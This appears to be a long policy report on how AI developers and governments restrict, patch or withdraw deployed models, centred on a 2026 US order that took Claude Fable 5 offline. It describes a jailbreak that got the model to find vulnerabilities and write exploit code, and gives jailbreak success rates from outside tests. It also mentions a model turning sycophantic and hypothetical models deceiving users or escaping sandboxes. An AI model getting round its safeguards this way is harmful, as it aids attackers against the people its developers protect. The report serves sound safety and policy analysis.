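This would be a far harder decision than shutting down Tay, because the company would have to interrupt thousands of legitimate users over a danger that most of them never saw, while still unsure how much harm the attackers could do. It is hard to tell from past voluntary withdrawals whether a real company would do it.

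### Restrictions and refusals that nobody records

The table is a small, biased sample. It includes only cases where the public noticed the fault or the developer disclosed it.

Users almost didn't find out about Fable 5's original safeguard, which Anthropic designed so that they wouldn't notice it. They learned of it from a paragraph on page 13 of a 319-page document, as the newsletter post *Grounded* notes. Without that paragraph, a researcher who received a poor answer would probably have blamed the model. Earlier in 2026, Goldman reports, developers had complained that Anthropic's quiet changes to its programming tool, Claude Code, made it perform worse. They noticed because they used the tool heavily. A change that affects one request in several thousand might never draw enough complaints for anyone to see a pattern.

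Decisions to do nothing are even harder to find. A company that discovers a fault, weighs the drawbacks of restricting the model and leaves it unchanged has little reason to announce it. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update before its release, but the public learned of those doubts only after the update had failed.

The record leaves out some restrictions, so developers seem less active than they are. It also leaves out some decisions not to act, which makes developers seem more willing to respond to the faults they find than they are.

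We can't infer from a list of quick withdrawals how often developers withdraw a model when they should. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose developers find 100 serious faults. Twenty become public, and the developers act on 18 of those. Only the companies know about the other 80, and they act on eight and disclose two of those eight. An outsider would know of 22 faults and see action on 20, a rate of 91 per cent, while the true rate would be 26 per cent.

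A better record would include faults that led to no action. OpenAI's July account is valuable partly because it describes failures that most outsiders could not have seen. But companies choose which accounts to publish, and they are likely to prefer ones in which their response worked.

### What safety frameworks promise

Some developers have tried to decide in advance what they will do about dangerous models. Anthropic published the first framework for this, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

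The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In the May 2025 version, it also committed to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed stricter safeguards than the company could supply immediately. For a model already in service, the obvious way to do this would be to restrict it.

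Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the earlier pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, explains the reasoning. The old policy required the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that the total risk depends on the whole industry. In its view, if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

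The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Some new commitments apply only when Anthropic can be confident that competitors are doing the same. The company concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge before the pledge had been tested.

The argument is stronger for some withdrawals than for others. If criminals can get equally dangerous help from a rival's model, withdrawing one model may prevent little harm. But if a model is deceiving its own users or escaping from its sandbox, withdrawing it would stop most of the harm, so a competitor's carelessness is no reason to leave it running. In its policy, a developer could keep a firm promise to withdraw the model in the second case but make withdrawal in the first depend on what competitors do.

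For models in service that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its classifiers, control who receives exemptions and keep looking for jailbreaks. These commitments concern the protections around the model and set no condition for taking it offline. In its non-binding plans of October 2024, Anthropic likewise proposed to patch a newly discovered jailbreak and, if no patch was ready, to adjust the model's prompting.

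In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it, though it would have had that freedom without the clarification.

People disagree about how much the rewrite removed from the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the drafting, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might abandon key commitments if competitors did not adopt similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding promise to pause. A critic replies in the post's discussion that the old text read as unconditional and that making it conditional was a massive change.

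Both have a point, but the critic's matters more for reversibility. A promise that a company can revise still constrains it somewhat, because the company must either keep the promise or change it in public, where employees and customers can object. Once the promise is gone, the company can decline to pause without revising anything.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers decide beforehand what would trigger a restriction, and make some triggers automatic so that the response is fast and reliable. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. That fairly describes the science, but it also means that when a deployed model begins to look dangerous, the company will be deciding how much danger is too much while weighing what it would lose by switching the model off.

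## Withdrawal by government order: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using it or its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening. This appears to be the first time the US government has forced a commercial AI product offline (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

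### From release to shutdown and back

Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Fable 5. It got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the White House, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*.

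*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei he was making a "bad decision", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

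At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

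Simon Willison still had access to Fable 5 at 9:01 pm, so he set a script to send the model a greeting about once a minute. According to the log that Willison (2026) published in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the script got its last reply at 9:57 pm and its first error at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. The log covers only one customer's access, but the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* puts the worldwide shutdown before midnight.

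Restoring the models took much longer, mainly because Anthropic had to satisfy the government first. Its technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing some organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers using it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer, although Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to restore their access as quickly as possible.

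### Why everyone lost access

The order covered anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, as well as organisations incorporated elsewhere. A provider can often estimate which country a request comes from, but Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Canadian engineer in Seattle from her American colleague. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

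Asking users for their passports would have solved only part of the problem, because many requests reach a model through other companies' software, including internal tools and agents that send prompts automatically. Anthropic would know which company held the account, but often not who was using the model. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a company could breach the rule if a foreign employee or contractor used the model through such a system.

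So Anthropic could obey within hours only by ignoring the distinction Lutnick had drawn. With several months' notice, it might have built identity checks for its own app and required business customers to check their staff. With only one evening, it had to either cut off too many people or risk prosecution.

Lutnick's second letter was much easier to apply. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. A provider can limit a withdrawal to a particular group only if it already knows who belongs to it. Anthropic knew which organisations had Mythos accounts, so it could reconnect the approved ones. As a result, Mythos 5 returned to some users five days before Fable 5, even though it had fewer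 safeguards.

The general shutdown may have had exceptions. US officials and company executives said the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government made its case mostly through unnamed officials. One, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to access the full cyber abilities of Mythos through Fable 5. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* reports that officials had also checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof".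 A White House official called export controls "a last resort", according to Politico, as cited in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Commerce officials have said less on the record. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, meaning the risk that they would reach users whom export law is meant to exclude. The word "now" suggests that something had improved.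 Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

On the night of the order, Anthropic first responded that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* argued that applying the order's standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers.

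After more than two weeks of testing, Anthropic published the stronger claim that its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. It said every model it tested could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. Anthropic said it had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block some harmless requests as a safety margin. In its view, the jailbreak only got the model to answer requests within this margin.

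The two sides also contradict each other about the phone calls and about whether Amodei was at a wellness retreat. Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the fault or pull the model and that Anthropic refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no technical details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

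The main question is whether the jailbreak could get more out of Fable 5 than Amazon's report showed. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the answers in the report were unremarkable, but weaker evidence about what else the same technique might have unlocked. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the company had a strong incentive to get its product back. It also gave no figures for how often the other models succeeded or how much prompting they needed. The government has not published an example of the "cyber weapon" that Sacks described.

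According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it seems to conflict with Kessler's answer, because he named CAISI when asked who had assessed the risk. It doesn't refute him, since strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw. The public also knows CAISI's opinion only through Anthropic, the company CAISI was assessing.

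The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since that model's approved users already faced fewer safeguards. A suspected breach may explain it. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Preventing unauthorized foreign access is closer to the usual purpose of export controls, but the claim rests on a single anonymous source, and Lutnick's letter did not mention it.

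Some observers suspected that the June order stemmed from a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, after a dispute over military use of its models, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the June order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. In August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's designation and ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). That ruling did not concern the June order, which came from a different department, but it makes the suspicion harder to dismiss.

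Independent lawyers have assessed the order more thoroughly than independent engineers have assessed the jailbreak. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal basis plausible and the facts unclear. On the evidence made public since then, the jailbreak looks too minor to justify a worldwide shutdown. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and officials did not have it on 12 June. They had a report from a credible company, and it would have been reasonable to want a brief pause while somebody checked it.

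### How much harm the order could avoid

If Anthropic's account is right, the withdrawal did very little about the danger that prompted it, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

Suppose that, without the order, attackers would have used the jailbreak to do harm A with abilities that other models share, and harm B with abilities that only Fable 5 has. After the withdrawal they still manage a share s of A by switching models. Then F is A + B, R is sA, and the share of harm that the withdrawal avoids is

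1 − sA / (A + B).

In an invented example of 100 break-ins, Anthropic's account implies that other models could help with all of them, so A is 100 and B is 0. If the attackers still carry out 95 per cent of them with another model, the withdrawal avoids 5 per cent of the harm. If the officials are instead right that the jailbreak opened the full abilities of Mythos, and 80 of the break-ins depend on those abilities, A is 20 and B is 80. The attackers still carry out 19 of the 20, so the withdrawal avoids 81 per cent of the harm. The difference between 5 and 81 per cent comes entirely from the technical question of what the jailbreak opened, which the two sides never settled in public.

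Willison logged the error message that customers received in place of Fable 5. It directed them to Opus 4.8, which, according to Anthropic's own tests, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit.

The government could also have ordered Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 offline, but not Kimi K2.7, whose weights were already public. The value of a withdrawal therefore depends heavily on how far the best hosted models are ahead of the best open ones. Fable 5's most advanced abilities may have been well beyond Kimi's, and an order that restricted access to those abilities would have been more valuable.

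The calculation also leaves out the effect on defenders. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told The Irish Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, because it cut off allied governments just when they were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence. The European Commission had only recently gained access. R should include any vulnerabilities that defenders would have found and repaired during those weeks, and the costs to customers who had built products on Fable 5.

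Officials may still have reason to act on an unproven warning, because access to a hosted model can be restored. Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported jailbreak while access was suspended, and restored access within about a day of getting permission. If officials think there is a small chance that B is enormous, a short interruption can be justified even if the warning turns out to be false. The argument weakens with every day the interruption lasts, and this one lasted more than two weeks.

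### The American legal basis

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show advanced models to the government before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that the scheme was voluntary and explicitly avoided a licensing regime. Lutnick's letter nevertheless imposed a licensing requirement on one company.

Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. BIS uses it to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export, with immediate effect and without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. The bureau had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Kessler said that other departments had not reviewed this one and did not need to.

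Mayer Brown reports that Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a section of the export regulations, allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is an odd basis for a ban that also covered Canadians and Norwegians, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using it worldwide.

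A more basic question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. The law treats releasing controlled source code to a foreign engineer in California as an export to the engineer's home country. A person who uses Fable 5 receives answers to prompts but never sees the model's weights or source code. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered it.

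The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that the government might argue that access to a model could amount to releasing the model itself, since someone who asks it enough questions can train a copy on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program as a release, even though programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

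Rozenshtein suggests that some individual answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. But that would more easily justify requiring a licence for dangerous answers than banning every conversation. A control on the weights alone would fit the law best. It would not affect ordinary users, but it would bar some of Anthropic's foreign researchers from the model they were supposed to repair.

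No reported ruling has settled whether the order was lawful. On 23 June, Legion, a legal-technology company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for the judge to cancel.

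The R Street Institute objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a port or a warehouse with serial numbers. Anthropic could use its servers as a chokepoint to cut off all users, but not to separate Americans from foreigners.

The letter may have influenced companies that did not receive it. On 26 June, at the government's request, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they bypass the voluntary process. Such a threat can delay or narrow a release without an order that a customer could challenge in court.

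No second order against a hosted model had become public by December 2026. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access, but it concerns chips and servers, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China and some other countries. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that it also formally rescinds a Biden-era AI export rule that had briefly controlled model weights.

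### The European power to recall a model

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request, "where necessary and appropriate", that the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can serve many different uses) restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk, but only if a formal evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. Withdrawal has no such condition in the text, which is surprising because it is the more drastic measure.

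Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer commitments to reduce the risk, as *Article 93* sets out. Providers also have procedural rights taken from EU product-safety law, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. That law generally requires an authority to state its reasons and to hear the company before acting, though in an emergency the authority can act first. Anthropic had asked for roughly this in June, when it said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process based on technical facts.

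A European order would also be easier to target. It would concern a model's availability on the EU market, so a provider could comply largely by blocking European accounts and IP addresses. Some people would get around the block, but the provider wouldn't have to check users' nationality or withdraw the model outside the EU.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, run evaluations, require corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Enforcement began on 29 August with formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some covered model security and how developers monitor their models after release, while others, sent to more than 30 companies, covered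 copyright and training data.

On 11 September, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a European Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall in connection with specific incidents. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies in October and had announced no breach or penalty.

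On 2 December an EU ban took effect on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the AI Office will enforce it. The ban applies to any such system, whichever model it runs on, and does not depend on Article 93. By then, no request under Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall a model had become public, so nobody yet knows how quickly the Commission could get a model off the market.

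## Repairing safeguards while the model stays online

A provider that finds a gap in a model's safeguards can often patch it without disconnecting any users. Several layers limit users' access to the model's full abilities, so the provider has to choose which to change.

### The layers around a model

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI. Its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) distinguishes protections in the model from protections in the system around it. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, changes the weights. The system prompt, classifiers and routing are outside the weights, so engineers can replace them separately.

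| Layer | How fast a provider can change it | How broadly the change acts |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Within hours, as with GPT-4o | On every conversation, though the model may not follow the instruction |
| Routing to a weaker model | Two days for Fable 5's AI-development requests, using a system already in place | On flagged requests only, but the user loses the stronger model for all of them |
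| Classifiers | Under three weeks for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier | On one subject, including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
| Refusal training | Usually slowest, because engineers have to retest the whole model | Potentially on every subject |

Classifiers are a sensible middle choice between editing the prompt and retraining the model. They are more reliable than an instruction in the prompt, and retraining one doesn't risk making the model less polite or worse at arithmetic. Training changes to the model itself can have unintended effects, as when the April 2025 update to GPT-4o made it sycophantic.

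Other layers work more slowly. Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025 also lists offline monitoring, access controls, threat intelligence and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Offline monitoring can't take back an answer the model has already given, but it can show engineers which classifier needs work.

### The classifier for Fable 5's return

While the June 2026 order kept Fable 5 offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the jailbreak that Amazon had reported. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

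The new classifier also interrupts harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often, so outsiders can't weigh these interruptions against the 99 per cent.

Critics had predicted this kind of drawback. In mid-June, Willison (2026) quoted an assessment that the prompts had worked because they were defensive requests, and that removing the ability behind them would make the model worse at fixing bugs. A classifier leaves that ability intact but has the same difficulty telling a defender from an attacker.

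It is also unclear how much danger the patch removed, because it is not settled what the jailbreak let users do. If Anthropic's account is right, blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could do everything in Amazon's report, so the patch probably served mainly to reassure officials.

### What 99 per cent on one technique shows

The figure is good evidence that Anthropic can close a known gap quickly. Someone who copies the reported method will nearly always fail on the first attempt.

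Persistent attackers have better odds. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 10 per cent for ten attempts and 63 per cent for a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, since a prompt that fails once will probably fail again, and a hundred blocked requests from one account ought to attract attention. But the calculation shows why a classifier needs monitoring behind it.

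The figure provides almost no information about techniques that Anthropic had not seen. Engineers aimed the classifier at one reported behaviour, and an attacker who learns that it no longer works will try something else.

Cisco's tests of 15 closed models show how much a result can depend on the kind of attack. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), single prompts got past the safeguards of Anthropic's models in a low single-digit percentage of attempts. When the attacker could adapt over a conversation, the rate rose to between 11 and 16 per cent. The rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18 to 73 per cent, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did better in long conversations than against single prompts, so the single-prompt rates alone were not enough to predict the rates in conversations. Cisco published these results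 before Fable 5's release, so they don't measure its classifiers.

A broader test, described in the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), did include Fable 5. The research non-profit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity or biology. It found 448 in xAI's Grok 4.5 and none in Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

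This is much stronger evidence than the 99 per cent figure, because FAR.AI is independent and tried many methods. But FAR.AI tried only methods that were already public. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in which FAR.AI had found nothing, to help with cyberattacks.

### The safety margin

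Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It prohibits help with harmful work such as ransomware, and it also blocks high-risk work with legitimate uses, such as writing exploits. It generally wants to allow low-risk work and benign tasks such as debugging, but it deliberately sets the classifier to block some of these requests too. This safety margin makes it less likely that the classifier will miss a harmful request.

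Lowering the risk score at which a provider blocks requests stops more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. In a hypothetical example, a classifier gives every request a risk score from 0 to 1, and the provider blocks anything above a threshold. Users send a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. With the threshold at 0.9, the provider blocks 90 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. With the threshold at 0.5, it blocks 99 harmful requests and 20,000 harmless ones.

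The wider margin stops nine more harmful requests and interrupts 19,000 more harmless ones, or about 2,100 for each harmful request stopped. If a missed harmful request does damage H and a false alarm costs c, the wider margin is worth having when

9H > 19,000c.

This is easy to satisfy if H is an attack on a hospital, but hard if H is a defaced web page. At the lower threshold, only about one in 200 blocked requests is harmful, so a single block is weak evidence against the person who sent the request.

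A lower threshold also stops some weak jailbreaks. Suppose a harmful request would normally score 0.95, but a jailbreak disguises it and lowers its score to 0.7. The request would get past a threshold of 0.9 but not one of 0.5. A better disguise that lowers the score to 0.3 would get past both.

The classifier will make some errors however well engineers train it. Security professionals running authorised tests write the same exploits as criminals, and the text of a request seldom proves who is asking or whether the target's owner has agreed.

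### Loosening the safeguards again

Providers can reduce false alarms by moving the threshold, which lets more harmful requests through, or by training a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic says it took the second approach for biology.

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked, so people asking about their lab results got a weaker model. Over several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch. It consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. The 7 August update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

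Fable 5 stayed in service throughout, so this is a better example of repair without interruption than the June classifier. Anthropic says it checked that the new version of the classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but it did not publish how often the classifier missed them. Outsiders therefore know how much more the classifier lets through, but not how much of the increase is harmful.

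In September, the successor model, Fable 5.1, came with looser cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises users of its programming tool about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session. Part of the fall comes from better classifiers, and part from Anthropic's decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Amazon's jailbreak had mostly got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities, so Fable 5.1 did much of the same work on request less than three months after a government order had taken Fable 5 offline.

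Anthropic is also offering looser safeguards to security and life-science professionals it has vetted. This avoids some of the trade-off between misses and false alarms, because the provider can consider what it knows about the person as well as how the request is worded.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

Providers can't fix every jailbreak at once. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale adds up four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

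The draft grades the jailbreak as a whole, but each score has its own bearing on the repair:

| Score | High when | Consequence for repair |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do much more than with existing tools, including other models | The repair is worth interrupting harmless users for |
| Breadth | One technique works on many tasks or targets | A narrow patch won't do, and the provider may have to block a whole subject for a while |
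| Ease of weaponisation | Someone with little skill can turn it into an attack | Attacks may follow soon after the technique gets out |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public or easy to find | The provider has no quiet period in which to work |

If a technique's capability gain is zero, it is rated CJS-0 and the other factors are not scored. A technique that scores low for discoverability gives engineers time to repair the safeguards, but only until somebody leaks it.

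Adding the scores can hide important differences. A jailbreak that gives experts a devastating new ability but is narrow, awkward and secret might score 4 + 1 + 0 + 0. A mildly useful one that everyone knows might score 1 + 1 + 1 + 2, for the same total of 5. Anthropic partly allows for this by treating the resulting level as a minimum, which reviewers can raise if a single output is dangerous enough, if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak works together with another.

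Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a later version of the scale, the Frontier Model Forum's version 1.0, which has much the same four scores, each from 0 to 3. This version gives the first score, capability gain, more weight by using it to limit how high or low the overall rating can go. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scale before then.

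Both scales measure capability gain relative to the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming nothing else could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Lowering a score because another tool offers the same capability is reasonable for old vulnerabilities, but it creates a bad incentive when that tool is a rival's poorly protected model. FAR.AI needed only about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. If developers can lower a score by pointing to a competitor's weak safeguards, the least careful company makes repairs less urgent for everyone.

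The scale would not have settled the June dispute either, because Amazon's jailbreak would rate CJS-0 by Anthropic's account and near the top by the officials' account. But with the scale, both sides would at least have known what they needed to measure.

For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. It does not promise a deadline for finishing the fixes. It does set deadlines for other companies when its models find flaws in their software. From January 2027, they will have 30 days to fix a serious flaw before Anthropic publishes it, or seven days if attackers are already using it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

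### Whether a patch counts as reversal

When a classifier blocks a request, the user gets no answer from Fable 5, just as if the model had been withdrawn. If all the remaining harm depends on new answers, the patch blocks 99 per cent of the harmful requests, and nobody can retry or get an answer elsewhere, then R/F is 0.01 and the patch prevents 99 per cent of that harm. Withdrawing the model would prevent at most the other 1 per cent, and it would cut off every legitimate user.

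But the patch leaves the ability in the weights, which Fable 5 shared with Mythos 5. Someone who stole the weights could use the ability without the classifiers, and an attacker with a new jailbreak could use it for as long as the jailbreak worked.

A patch also applies only to future requests. If somebody used the jailbreak in the three days before the June shutdown, the new classifier did not affect the code they had already obtained.

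Withdrawal has the same limit, but a patch also needs upkeep. Engineers have to respond to new jailbreaks and retest the safeguards for each new model. They rely partly on outsiders to report failures, which is why AI Frontiers argues for better reporting channels and why Anthropic opened a programme for reports on Fable 5. The provider can also change its mind about what to block, as Anthropic did with vulnerability finding.

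A patch is better understood as a restriction that the provider has to keep enforcing. It comes closest to reversing the deployment when the harm requires many new answers from the model. A spammer who needs 10,000 messages a day can't do much if only 1 per cent get past the classifier, but someone who needs a single working exploit may need the classifier to fail only once.

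## Banning accounts

When a provider bans an account, it stops serving one customer and leaves the model unchanged, whereas a safeguard patch changes what a hosted model will do for everybody. Providers ban accounts often. Anthropic banned 11.4 million between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. The difficulty is that the provider wants to stop a person but can block only what it can identify, such as an account or a network address.

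### What a provider can block

An account does not reliably correspond to one person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one operator in Bangladesh who used 29 accounts to produce fake political news. In another case, a reseller used one account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers.

Sometimes the account's owner has done nothing wrong. A business customer's software identifies itself to the provider with an API key, which works like a password. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties and media, and ran the campaign for a month entirely on keys stolen from customers. Cancelling a stolen key stops the thief from using it, but also interrupts the owner's software until the owner installs a new key.

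Payment methods and network addresses help a provider work out which accounts belong together. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), shared payment methods and coordinated timing were among the signs connecting accounts that DeepSeek used. But blocking a credit card or network address can affect the wrong person, because the card may be stolen and strangers often share an address.

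To ban a company, the provider has to know which company is behind an account. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency and banned the agency. The Chinese developer MiniMax was harder to trace. Anthropic says MiniMax accessed its models through a shell company that had no obvious link to MiniMax.

The broadest bans block whole countries. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China and blocks access from Iran, yet it found three accounts whose users worked for Iranian state propaganda bodies. The users had disguised their location but named their employers in conversations with Claude. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that OpenAI has had the same problem with Russia.

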